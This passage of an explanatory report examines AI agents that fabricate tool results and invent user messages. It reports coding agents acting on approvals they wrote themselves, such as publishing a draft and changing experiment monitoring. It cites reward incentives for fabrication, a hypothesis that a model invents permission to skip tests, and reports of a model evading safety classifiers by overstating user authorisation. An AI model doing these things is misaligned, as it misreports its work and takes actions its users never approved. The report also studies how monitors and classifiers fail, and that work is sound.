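That also explains why the monitor did little to help with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. A total calculated from half a table agrees with the half the agent received. And because a cut-off result doesn't produce an error, the monitor didn't intervene at all in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs.

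Some of the improvement may have come from the advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model than any of the four agents, and the monitor called a language model more than six times per run on average. The share of correct answers rose most for the two Llama models, from 19 to 39 percent and from 33 to 55 percent, as one would expect if advice from a stronger model were helping. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less with the monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points.

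The grading is another small source of doubt, because all the judges that Kaynar and colleagues compared were Claude models. The judges agreed on 94 percent of a sample of runs, but they could share a bias, including one that affects how they grade Claude Haiku. This probably doesn't change the overall result, because most of the answers were easy to compare with a known result.

### When a complete answer scores better

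Reinforcement learning can encourage fabrication if the scorer sees only the final answer. Suppose a tool has failed and the agent can either admit this or invent a result. An admission earns 0. An invented result earns 1 if the scorer accepts it, which happens with probability q, and loses c points if the scorer rejects it. The expected reward for inventing a result is

q − (1 − q)c

This is greater than 0 whenever q is greater than c / (1 + c). If rejected answers lose no points, inventing a result scores better on average than admitting failure, even if the scorer accepts only one invention in a hundred. With a penalty of 1 point, inventing scores better only if the scorer accepts more than half of the inventions. Training would then make whichever behaviour scores higher more likely, whether or not anyone intended it.

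Gurram's results suggest that a weak scorer can accept many invented answers. One common shortcut compares a few words of the answer with a stored reference text. In runs without altered calls, it marked 63.4 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers as correct. Gurram's scoring program, which checked what tools had run and what they had returned, accepted only 5.6 percent. Gemini had used no tool in 94 percent of those runs, but its answers mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to pass the word comparison.

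People made similar mistakes. Three annotators labelled 100 traces using short descriptions of the tasks, and their majority verdict differed from the program's on 18. In eight of these, the agent had used no tool but described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. They agreed closely with one another, so their agreement wasn't a sign that the labels were right.

This shows that some scoring methods would reward fabrication if a developer trained on them, but not that any developer did. Neither Gurram nor Kaynar and colleagues trained a model under different rewards, which would test the explanation directly.

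Kaynar and colleagues added a short instruction telling agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. When the operating system refused access to a file, fabrication fell from about 15 to 6 percent. With partial data, the instruction didn't help, and fabrication rose from 38 to 40 percent. So after a refusal, some agents could evidently report the failure but gave a value anyway unless told not to. Training that favours complete answers could produce this behaviour. So could pretraining, since a command in a document usually comes with its output.

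Masking real tool output during training wouldn't remove this incentive. An invented result in the final answer is part of the assistant's own message, so rewarding that answer also reinforces the invention.

Training may not push every model equally toward fabrication. DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from failed tools about equally often, but Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often. Both had the same tools and faced the same faults, so the difference presumably comes from the models. Some of it may be because DeepSeek-V4 is a reasoning model, but the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of the rest of its training.

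## Does the model keep track of who wrote which words?

A chat model's activations carry information about the role of each piece of text, but the text's style and position in the conversation can outweigh the role tag. Some models can distinguish their own messages from a user's when the wording is identical, while others show no sign of doing so. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because researchers need a model's weights to measure its activations.

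### Reading a role from activations

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer gives every token its own list of activations. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict some property of the token. To predict a role r, the probe multiplies the activations h by a list of weights and adds a constant:

sᵣ = wᵣ · h + bᵣ

A standard formula then turns the scores for all the roles into probabilities that sum to one:

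P(r | h) = exp(sᵣ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The probe isn't part of the model and doesn't affect the model's output. If the probe works, the activations contain enough information to predict the role, but the model might not use that information.

Ordinary conversations make poor training data for a role probe because user messages differ from other text in style as well as in their tags. A probe could do well just by recognising questions and requests. Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking 250 passages of web text for each model and putting each passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, which gave 1,250 sequences. The same words appeared under every tag, so the probe could learn only from the tag's effect on them.

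The researchers trained a separate probe at each layer and left out the activations of the tags. Some templates put the final answer after a block of reasoning, so the probes could have identified answers by their position. To prevent this, they added random filler text to the other roles.

### A conversation about gardening

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes to a real conversation, in which a beginner asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes and then where and when to plant them in Austin, Texas. The model reasons before each answer in sentences such as "The user wants a concise yet informative answer". The researchers ran the same text through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single user message.

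The table shows the average probability, in percent, that the middle-layer probe gave to each text's original role.

| Text | Correct tags | No tags | Everything in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| The model's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |
| The user's messages | 74 | 75 | 82 |

Removing the tags hardly changed the results, even though the probes had learned only from tags. When the reasoning was inside user tags, the probe assigned the user role a probability of only 2 percent. Ye and colleagues infer that reasoning tags and reasoning-like style have the same effect on the activations, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

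One conversation could be a fluke, so they repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations. The next table again shows average probabilities in percent, but only for text that users wrote, first in its correct user tags and then in tool tags.

| Model | User role, in user tags | Tool role, in user tags | User role, in tool tags | Tool role, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 9.3 |
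| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 3.8 | 85.2 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 5.3 | 78.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 4.1 | 75.7 | 19.5 |

If the probes followed the tags, the last column would be close to 100. The tags had even less effect on text in the assistant's style. The probes still gave the assistant role 85 to 98 percent when that text was in tool tags. Ye and colleagues think this is why text that imitates a role can gain that role's authority.

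### Is there really no boundary?

The results of Ye and colleagues support the claim that style usually affects these probes' measurements more than the role tag does. This is weaker than their conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations.

The probes' success is evidence of at least some boundary between roles. The training passages differed only in their tags, so a probe could identify the role in new passages only if the tag had changed the activations of the words that followed.

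The tool tags also lowered the probability of the user role relative to the tool role. In gpt-oss-20b, the user role was at least 2,000 times as probable as the tool role under user tags, but only about nine times as probable under tool tags. In the other three models, the ratio was 17 to 23 under user tags and 4 to 8 under tool tags. These ratios are rough because they compare averages over many tokens.

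Probabilities can make such a shift look small. Suppose there are only two roles, and a text's style puts the user score 6 points above the tool score. If a tool tag then halves that lead to 3 points, the probability of the user role falls only from 99.8 to 95 percent. Ye and colleagues describe tags as "weak offsets" to style.

The activations may also contain directions that encode the tag regardless of style. A probe trained only on web text wouldn't necessarily find them, since the style of that text doesn't depend on the tag. Researchers could look for them by training a probe on user-like, assistant-like and reasoning-like text under every tag. The paper doesn't report such a probe, but it does report results for the web-text kind at the other layers. Style dominated from the early layers onward, so the choice of layer probably doesn't explain the result.

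The tag could also affect the model's reply without leaving much of a trace in the words of the message, because the model can use the tags' activations directly when it writes. The probes left those activations out.

The probe scores help predict the model's behaviour. In 160 prompts where the system message and the user's message gave conflicting instructions, Ye and colleagues used the ratio of the system and user scores to predict whether gpt-oss-20b would follow the user. The prediction had an AUC of 0.74, which means that it would rank a random case where the model followed the user above a random case where it didn't 74 percent of the time. Guessing would do this 50 percent of the time, and a prediction based on the number of tokens would do it 59 percent of the time. The scores leave a lot of the behaviour unexplained, and this result doesn't show that they cause it.

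### Models that obey their tags

Even a model that relied entirely on style would usually seem to obey its tags, because style and tag agree in ordinary conversations. Ye and colleagues add that models resist many imitations because they have learned to recognise common ones.

A better test gives the model the same sentence in different roles. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2025) did this with GPT-3.5. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and another sentence told it to ignore that rule. The model refused every time when that sentence was in the user's message, but only 74 percent of the time when it was in the system message, which has the authority to change the rule.

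GPT-3.5 was therefore sensitive to something other than wording. The tag is the most obvious explanation, but the sentence also came earlier in the conversation when it was in the system message, so its position may explain some of the difference.

After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to resist such overrides, it refused 99.8 percent of the time in the first case and 99.2 percent in the second. It now refused more often, but almost regardless of where the sentence came from.

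### Models that mark their own messages

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 open-weight models on neutral descriptions of about 50 to 65 tokens, such as an account of a ledger page with three entries. These texts have almost no role-specific style. The study compares the models' activations when the same text appears in an assistant message, a user message and a system message.

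The word "self" in the title refers only to telling one's own role from others, and the paper doesn't address whether models have experiences. Any text in an assistant message counted as the model's own, even if the model hadn't written it, because the conversation is the only record a model has of what it wrote.

The main measure compares distances between the three versions. If D is the distance between the activations of two versions, and A, U and S stand for assistant, user and system, then

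R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

Suppose the user and system versions are 1 unit apart and the assistant version is 4 units from each of them. Then R_A is 0.25, and the corresponding ratio for each of the other two versions is 1.6. The assistant version has the smallest ratio because it is farthest from the other two. A layer passes if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 percent of the texts. A model has what Li and colleagues call a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third passes.

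Thirteen of the 25 models had a self-index. In Qwen3.8-27B, all 64 layers passed. The other 12 models may still represent the roles differently, because a model whose three versions are all equally far apart keeps the roles separate but fails this test.

The self-index also goes with differences in what the model predicts. Li and colleagues then asked each model who had written the message and counted how often it answered "you". They said that a model recognised its own messages if it gave this answer at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either of the other two. Seven models passed. The table shows how often each one answered "you", in percent, when it could reason first. (MiMo answered without writing any reasoning.)

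| Model | Assistant message | User or system message, whichever was higher |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35 | 12 |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17 | 5 |

"Recognise" is generous for the models at the bottom, since EXAONE failed to claim more than four-fifths of its own messages.

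All seven models had a self-index. If recognition and the self-index were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, but several are closely related, including three Qwen models among the 12 without a self-index. The pattern is probably real, but less certain than that probability implies.

### Changing the mark

Unlike Ye and colleagues, Li and colleagues also edited the activations. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then replaced the values along those directions with values from the other version:

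x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here x is the token's activations, y is the same token's activations in the other role, and B contains the eight directions. Everything outside those directions stays the same.

They edited six of the seven models. When an assistant message received the user version's values, the models answered "you" at most 7 percent of the time. The reverse edit made them claim some of the user's messages, but the effect varied. The share rose from 0 to about 46 percent in gpt-oss-20b and barely changed in GLM-5.3-Flash. Edits in random directions had much less effect. The edited models could still report the last number in the message and do multiplication, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

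The researchers also tested the edits in a number-guessing game where the model is never asked who wrote what. In one message, the writer claims to have picked a secret number. If the model wrote that message, it should wait for a guess, and if the user wrote it, the model should guess. In gpt-oss-20b, with one version of the rules, the first edit lowered by 53 percentage points the share of games in which the model waited after its own announcement. The reverse edit raised by 56 points the share in which it waited after the user's announcement. In Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, the first edit made no difference. The results for gpt-oss-20b are good evidence that a model can use information about who wrote a message to decide what to do, which a probe can't show.

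The role tag may not be the only thing that helps the models identify their own messages. In all seven models, the template adds something to earlier assistant messages that user and system messages lack, such as an empty reasoning block. Li and colleagues removed that block from Qwen3.8-27B's messages. When the model ran without reasoning, the share of its own messages that it claimed as its own fell from 79 to 10 percent, and only 9 of the 64 layers still passed the distance test. When it ran with reasoning, it still claimed 63 percent.

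The paper compares Qwen3.8-27B with Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, which have the same architecture but no self-index. Li and colleagues suggest that a self-index might come from training models as agents, where it helps to distinguish the model's own actions from everything else. A simpler explanation for part of the difference could be that the two older models' templates don't add the empty block.

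The results also depend on message order. In the main test, the assistant message opens the conversation, which is unusual. When a user's request came first, Gemma-4-31B recognised its own messages as well, even though its template adds no extra formatting to them.

### Do the two papers conflict?

The two papers' findings are mostly compatible because they tested different situations. Both found that a tag has a detectable effect on the activations when the words stay the same. Only Ye and colleagues also tested text whose style contradicts its tag. A model could easily rely on the tag when the text offers no other clue to who wrote it, and on style when it does.

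The gpt-oss models, which are in both papers, seem to keep track of who wrote which words. With neutral text, gpt-oss-20b identified 78 percent of its own messages as its own, and none of the others. But when text sounded like a user and had a tool tag, the probe still favoured the user role by a wide margin.

The papers do conflict on the strongest version of the claim, that the activations contain no boundary at all. Li and colleagues found a boundary in at least some models, and changing it changed the models' answers. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, their edits had the most effect at the tokens that close a message. Ye and colleagues left these tokens, among others, out of their probes, so the probes may have missed some of the information that the models use.

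Neither paper provides much evidence about long conversations with agents. Li and colleagues used short texts and didn't test tool messages. In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between the assistant version and the others was 99 percent as large in the last third of a text as in the first, but that covers only about 60 tokens.

### Shortcuts in learning roles

Models may rely on style and position because these cues are easier to learn than tags. Wang and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system message gives a task and the user's message provides the input. In one example, the task is to predict whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. The user's message is "What if humans could live forever?", and the correct reply is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

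The fine-tuned model got much better at sticking to the system's task, but its replies stayed largely the same when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task, whichever role they came from. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped considerably. On one set of difficult user messages, the share the model handled correctly rose from 33 to 96 percent.

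As another shortcut, the improved model treated text near the start of the conversation as the instruction. It was always correct on a simple password check, but its accuracy fell below 50 percent when the researchers put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the task. Inserting blank tokens also weakened the system message's influence on the model. Changing only the numbers that encode each token's position weakened it too, so distance from the start mattered even when the words were the same.

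Ye and colleagues found something similar in gpt-oss-20b, which they hadn't fine-tuned. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system message about 100 tokens in. The probe gave that message only about a 5 percent probability of being system text, but gave close to 100 percent to untagged text at the beginning. Since the model's standard format always opens with a system message, position is normally a reliable clue to whether text is system text.

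### A gap between the roles

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy that makes position a better clue. Models receive a position number for each token, normally 0, 1, 2 and so on. They add a gap of d between the system and user messages, so if the last system token is number k, the first user token is number k + 1 + d. With k = 8 and d = 512, the numbering jumps from 8 to 521. The order within each message stays the same, and during fine-tuning the model learns to use the gap.

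The method was tested on Llama and Gemma-2-9b-it, with four sets of user messages meant to override the system's task. The table shows the percentage of cases each model handled correctly after training on the original examples.

| Test set | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 90 | 85 | 99 | 99 |
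| Gandalf Ignore | 86 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| TensorTrust Extraction | 33 | 62 | 70 | 92 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 33 | 37 | 37 | 50 |

The gap helped in five of the eight comparisons, made no difference in two and hurt in one. Training the tokens that mark the roles barely helped Llama. On ordinary password checks, the gap lowered Llama's accuracy only slightly, from 98 percent to 96 or 97.

These are useful gains, but Llama still failed nearly two-thirds of the hardest set. The experiments also had just one system message and one user message, so they don't show how to number a conversation with dozens of user, assistant and tool messages. And because Wang and colleagues looked only at the models' replies, it is unclear whether the gap gave the models a better representation of roles or just another shortcut. (Other designs add a role signal to every token inside the model.)

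### From misreading a role to writing in it

None of this shows that models write another party's turn because they misjudge authorship. Li and colleagues came closest, because their edits changed the model's next-token predictions as well as its answers. When they gave a user message the assistant version's values, the predictions within that message moved at least halfway towards those for an assistant message. But they excluded special tokens, including the ones that begin and end turns, so we can't tell from the results whether the edits made a new user turn more likely. In the guessing game, the edited models played the other player's role but still wrote as the assistant.

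Ye and colleagues didn't apply their probes to a model that was writing an unrequested user turn or making up tool output. They also didn't test user-like text inside assistant tags, which is what a model produces when it writes "Human:" and a request in its own message. If style outweighs the tags there too, the model could later mistake that request for a real one, and the writing error would have caused the misattribution.

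A model can also write the user's turn without misidentifying who wrote what. Llama 3 did so when the software failed to stop at its end-of-turn token, which explains the behavior without any change in the model's activations. Dwyer's cases, in which Claude attributed its own instructions to the user, look more like errors these probes and edits might explain, but only Anthropic can examine Claude's activations.

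## What happens when an agent takes its own words for the user's instructions?

The agent may carry out an instruction that nobody gave. In 2026, users reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had published an unfinished article and changed how it monitored an experiment because of messages it had written itself. The most likely explanation is that the model writes the user's reply and then mistakes it for a real one, often after the software has restarted the model without any reply from the user. However, nobody has published the raw record that could confirm this.

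### Reports from Claude Code

Dwyer (2026) describes two cases from January in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*. In the first, he asked Claude to preview an article on his own computer and list the five worst typos or errors. Claude found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft with the typos still in it. When Dwyer asked whether it had really done that, Claude answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and published the article again.

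In the second case, Claude failed to find some of the cheap flights Dwyer wanted and asked whether to search again. It then answered its own question as Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" and saying he would check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer first noticed the problem on 27 January. He doesn't say which model he was using, and his evidence is screenshots. He had turned off permission prompts, so Claude could publish the article without asking him.

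In April, Dwyer added two cases from other people. Someone on Reddit showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip) and then claiming the user had given the instruction. A programmer called nathell shared a transcript in which Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" (that is, save the changes to the project's history) and then gave approval in nathell's name.

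Edward James Young started the forum thread *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* the same month. He and another user had Claude Code running in a loop to check on training runs. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and acted on it. Some of these messages asked for a change in the monitoring, which Claude then made. Young gave two examples, one from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

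Another user in the thread posted part of a log from the end of March, when they were using Opus 4.6. Claude asked whether to commit its work and update the project's instructions. A notice then reported that a background agent had finished an experiment. The next line approved both steps and also chose a new default setting for the project. Claude had read one file when the user interrupted to say that they hadn't typed that line. Claude agreed that the message wasn't the user's, said that it had made no changes and promised to disregard the message.

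Claude's statements about who wrote a message are weak evidence, whether it attributes the message to the user or to itself. It blamed Dwyer when he asked an open question, but backed down when the other user denied writing the message. It may have accepted that denial without checking the conversation.

A newer model, Opus 4.8, had a related problem. yurukusa's *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) lists bug reports from GitHub, where Anthropic collects them. Claude Code can run several tool calls at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others and leave their results empty. According to one report, Opus 4.8 then made up both the missing output and a user instruction. Users who went back to Opus 4.7 reportedly saw far fewer invented results, or none. Going back may not help with invented user messages, since Young had seen those in 4.7. yurukusa sells a handbook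 about such failures, so the list is more useful for finding reports than for judging how common the failures are.

### The same model in Cursor

The code editor Cursor has an agent that can run on Claude. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 on 27 May 2026. The agent offered three options, A, B and C. A message choosing B then appeared, with the word "Human:", a date and time, and the tags that Cursor puts around users' messages. The user hadn't sent it, but the agent responded as if they had.

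A member of Cursor's staff confirmed two faults. The software sometimes told the model that its last response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even when the response was complete. The model also copied tags from its prompt into its own output, where they could look like a new message from the user. The staff member later said that the first fault had become much less common in newer versions, but the company was still tracking the second.

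This is the most informative of the reports, because the diagnosis comes from people who can inspect the software. It also makes it less likely that a bug found only in Claude Code explains all the cases. Since both products were running Claude, we can learn little from it about other companies' models. Dwyer mentions that readers had seen similar problems on ChatGPT's website, but gives no details.

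### Could the harness have mislabelled the text?

Dwyer originally blamed the harness. He thought Claude Code was labelling the model's internal reasoning as user messages, which would explain why Claude attributed them to him so confidently. He later added that several readers doubted this because they had seen similar problems elsewhere.

In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a software fault that made Claude Code treat text from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic messages from other programs) as if someone had typed it. In auto mode, where a classifier decides which actions may run without a permission prompt, such text could count as approval for an action that was waiting for permission.

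Wu Long's *The Message You Never Sent* describes an even clearer case, in which the model didn't have to misread anything. When the main model in OpenClaw, another agent program, reached its usage limit, OpenClaw switched to a different model and got an answer. But it replaced the user's message in the saved conversation with a recovery prompt that the user had never written.

A harness can also introduce false user text when it shortens a long conversation. In *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, a user of Cursor's command-line agent reports that a summary included quotations they never wrote, such as a request to build a program on Amazon's cloud. The agent searched for files that had never existed. This account relies largely on the agent's explanation, which deserves the same caution as Claude's statements about authorship.

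Mislabelling doesn't explain why the words sounded like a user's. If Claude Code had only moved the model's reasoning into the user's role, the text should have read like reasoning, but Claude had no reason to tell itself that Dwyer would look up the flights by hand. Something must have written a reply in Dwyer's voice before any program could mislabel it.

The log from March also suggests that the label was correct. In that excerpt, the user's typed message has one symbol in front of it and Claude's replies have another. The invented approval has Claude's symbol. The notice about the background agent has it too, so the symbol doesn't prove that the model wrote the approval, but Claude Code evidently wasn't displaying the approval as something the user had typed.

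### Could the model have written the user's reply?

The model could open a real user turn with special tokens or write the user's reply inside its own message. One commenter in Young's thread suspected that Claude had garbled the tags and continued as if it were inside the user's message.

The typed "Human:" in Young's cases and the copied tags in Cursor look more like ordinary text in Claude's own message. When Claude later reads the conversation, it may mistake the reply for the user's because of the reply's style, which outweighed the role tag in the probe experiments. This would explain both the invented instruction and Claude's insistence that Dwyer had sent it, even if the labels were correct.

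The user-like text from Claude Opus 5 makes this more plausible, but the circumstances were different. According to *What Claude saw below*, a prompt that ended in stray formatting, such as a heading mark with no heading, could trigger it. That leaves the model something to complete, whereas Dwyer's agent had just finished a list of typos.

### A question with nobody there to answer

The model's ability to write a user's reply doesn't explain why it does so at a particular moment. In four of the cases, the invented message answered a question Claude had just asked: whether to search for flights again, whether to commit nathell's code, whether to commit the work in the March log, and which of three options to take in Cursor.

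In an ordinary chat, the user's answer would come next, but an agent's harness may call the model again because a background task has finished. nathell thinks this is what went wrong. Several commands finished after Claude asked its question, and Claude Code reported this as user input. Claude then had a new turn from the "user" but no answer, so it supplied one. The March log has the same sequence, with a question, a notice about a background agent and then an approval.

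Claude Code adds to the confusion by putting a lot of other text in the user's role. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 saved conversations, which contained 17,305 entries with that role. A simple text filter classified 86.7 percent of them as probably not typed by a person. Most of these were tool results, and others contained reminders or instructions that Claude Code had inserted. The conversations all came from one developer, and the share would be lower for people who use fewer tools. In these conversations, the user tag usually doesn't mean that a person wrote the entry, though the entry's formatting gives the model other clues about where it came from.

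In July 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that each background notification states that no human input has occurred. The stated reason in the release note is "preventing fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on", which is the closest thing to an official acknowledgement of the problem. The change fits nathell's account well, because it would make little sense if the notifications had no part in the failure. The release note has no figures for how often the approvals occurred or whether the change worked. It is also unclear from the wording whether Claude still writes these approvals but no longer acts on them.

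By then, according to ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8*, Claude's interface had also begun to accept system messages in the middle of a conversation, so a harness could update an agent's permissions or surroundings without using the user's turn. Claude Code soon started sending these messages. Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, proposed a fix for vLLM, whose version of the interface rejected them because it allowed only the roles "user" and "assistant".

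Young's monitoring loops may need a different explanation, since he doesn't mention any unanswered question. A long run of checks and reports with no user message might make the model more likely to write one next. A commenter compared this to an experiment in which a chatbot repeated the word "poem" several hundred times and then began producing other text, some of it copied from its training data. The comparison is loose, because a monitoring loop contains real results rather than one repeated word. Dwyer's readers also linked the fault to conversations that had nearly filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, but nobody has tested either idea.

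The harness could also make the mistake harder for the model to notice. In April 2026, Anthropic described a fault in Claude Code that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so the model carried on "without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". An agent in that state might find an approval in its history and have no record of making it up. This link to invented approvals is only a guess. Anthropic blamed the fault for forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

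### Does the model give itself the permission it wants?

A commenter in Young's thread raised a more worrying possibility. Suppose a model could get a better score in training by skipping a difficult test, but has also learned to obey the user. If it imagines the user saying it may skip the test, it no longer has to choose between the better score and obeying the user. Another reader compared this to motivated reasoning, in which people accept an argument because they like its conclusion.

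This is a hypothesis, and the cases don't support it much. Claude did approve its own deployment and commits, but a model that only predicted the user's reply would often do the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Clicking a button isn't quite the same as typing an answer, but "yes" is a good guess at what the user would type.

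The sample is also biased. Dwyer suspects that people notice the fault mainly when Claude gives itself permission to do something harmful. In the flight search, Claude told itself to stop, which seems to count against the hypothesis. But stopping also let it avoid a difficult task, so someone could argue that it had an incentive to stop. Researchers can't test the hypothesis properly unless they decide in advance what the model has an incentive to do.

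They could then compare the user replies Claude invents with real users' replies to the same questions. If Claude is only predicting the user, approvals should be about equally common in both sets. If it is inventing permission, its replies should favour the rewarded action more often than the real ones do, especially just after something has blocked that action.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported rare cases of Claude Mythos 5.1 getting around safety classifiers or broken permission checks during internal use, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases are closer to what the commenter feared than most public reports are. But exaggerating a real permission is different from writing a new message in the user's name, and a model could exaggerate a permission without confusing the roles.

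### The record that would decide

To find out where an invented message came from, an investigator would need the raw tokens the model generated and the exact input it received on the next call, both with role tags.

| What happened | Tokens the model generated | Input to the next call |
|---|---|---|
| The harness relabelled the model's text | The words, in the assistant's message or reasoning | The same words, under a user tag |
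| The harness added the message itself | No such words | The words, under a user tag |
| The model typed the reply in its own message | The words, perhaps after a typed "Human:" | The same words, under an assistant tag |
| The model opened a user turn | An end-of-turn token, a user tag, then the words | Depends on how the harness handled the extra turn |

The screenshots don't show which of these happened, because they show the conversation as the harness displays it. Saved transcripts are better, but the harness writes those too. A developer could learn more by recording what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers and what comes back. If the invented words arrive in Claude's reply and Claude Code sends them back labeled as the user's, Dwyer was right about the harness. He was wrong if they go back labeled as Claude's, because then Claude misread a correct record. Diagnosing cases in which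 the model opens a user turn may still require the raw tokens, which Anthropic has but its customers normally don't.

Researchers can't tell from one record why the model wrote the message at that moment. To find out, they would have to rerun the conversation many times from just before the invented reply, changing one thing at a time. They could remove Claude's question, shorten the history, or add a sentence saying that no person has spoken. If the unanswered question is the main cause, removing it should eliminate most of the invented replies, while shortening the history should make little difference. If the length of the loop matters most, the results should be reversed.

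### Search results credited to the user

A model can also make the opposite mistake and attribute text from a tool to the user. In 2025, a user of the search company Kagi's AI assistant complained that Claude 3.7 did this after searching the web. Its later replies kept describing the user as "showing" it the information. It seemed to treat the information as files that the user uploaded again with every message, and it kept discussing them after the conversation had changed topic.

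The most likely reason is that the assistant's software had put the search results in the user's messages. If so, Claude read its input correctly when it concluded that the text came from the user, because the text had a user label. The explanation that best fits the invented approvals is almost the reverse, that the model ignores a correct label. A developer could fix the Kagi problem by labelling search results clearly, but clearer labels may not help a model that already ignores them.

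The mistake was fairly harmless, since the user only got some odd replies. It would matter more if a web page contained an instruction, because the model might treat a stranger's words as if they came from the user.

### From a wrong attribution to a real action

If a chatbot invents a message from the user, the user can usually read and correct it, but an agent may act on the message first. Dwyer could unpublish his draft in a few minutes, but deleting a database or shutting down a server might be irreversible. Even harmless replies can be expensive. The Cursor user's usage page showed several large requests from the minutes around the incident, and the user later received about $30 in compensation.

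Permission prompts would have given Dwyer a chance to stop the deployment. They are less common now that Claude Code often lets the auto-mode classifier decide. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that this arrangement matched or outperformed human approval in the company's tests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text. Anthropic designed it this way so that the agent couldn't persuade it to approve something. This protects against invented approvals if Claude typed the approval in its own message, because the classifier never receives that text and judges the action by what the user actually said. But if the harness recorded the approval under the user's role, the classifier reads it as the user's and the protection fails.

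Consent is hard to judge even when the user really wrote the messages. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier let through about nine (17 percent). In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up some proposed changes without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history.

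An agent that mistakes its own words for the user's can pass the mistake on when it delegates work. When Claude Code starts a subagent (a second agent for part of the task), the main agent's instruction becomes the subagent's user message. If the main agent has invented the user's approval for a deletion and tells a subagent to carry it out, the subagent receives that instruction under a real user tag and can't tell from its own conversation that no person gave it. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task before the main agent hands it over, when it can still be compared with the user's original messages.

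*What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of 58 releases between May and July, describes similar restrictions on messages between agents. A parent agent can assign work to a subagent, but its message no longer counts as human approval. A message from another session doesn't count either, even if it says the user has agreed.

How often any of this happens is unknown. Dwyer saw the fault a few times in one day and then not again for months. Neither he nor Young says how many sessions went normally, and nobody can count the invented messages that users never noticed. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier models to hallucinate inputs, but that comparison doesn't give a rate for invented user messages.

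## How do developers prevent role confusion, and how well does it work?

Developers can reliably stop a model from starting another party's turn, because the software around the model controls when generation ends. They can also keep an invented approval from triggering an action by taking approvals through a button instead of the conversation. No measure yet reliably stops a model from describing a result it never received, or from mistaking its own words for the user's. Most published tests involve attackers who plant instructions in a message or document, so the evidence on ordinary role confusion is largely indirect.

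### Cutting the text off

A stop sequence is the simplest safeguard. It adds almost no overhead, although a program that displays the reply as it arrives has to hold back a few characters whenever they might be the start of the sequence.

A stop sequence of "Human:" would have caught the invented messages that Young saw in Claude Code, because they began with that word. It would have missed the unlabeled approval that led to Dwyer's draft being published.

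The string also turns up in good answers. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that reads old chat logs, in which every question starts with "Human:". The correct code has to contain that string, so the stop sequence cuts the code off partway through. If, for illustration, one reply in 500 contains the string for a good reason and one in 2,000 contains an invented message, four out of five stops would damage a good reply. The developer could require a blank line before the string, but a film script or a log file may have a blank line there too.

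A gentler option is to treat the string as a warning. The harness lets the model finish and shows the reply to the user, so the chat-log program isn't cut off. But the harness doesn't run any tool call that comes after the string, so an invented instruction can't trigger one until someone has looked at it.

For agents that use the ReAct format, the equivalent stop sequence is "Observation:", which also fails if the model skips the label. Nobody seems to have measured how often stop sequences catch invented turns in practice, or how often they cut off good replies.

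### Forbidding another party's role tag

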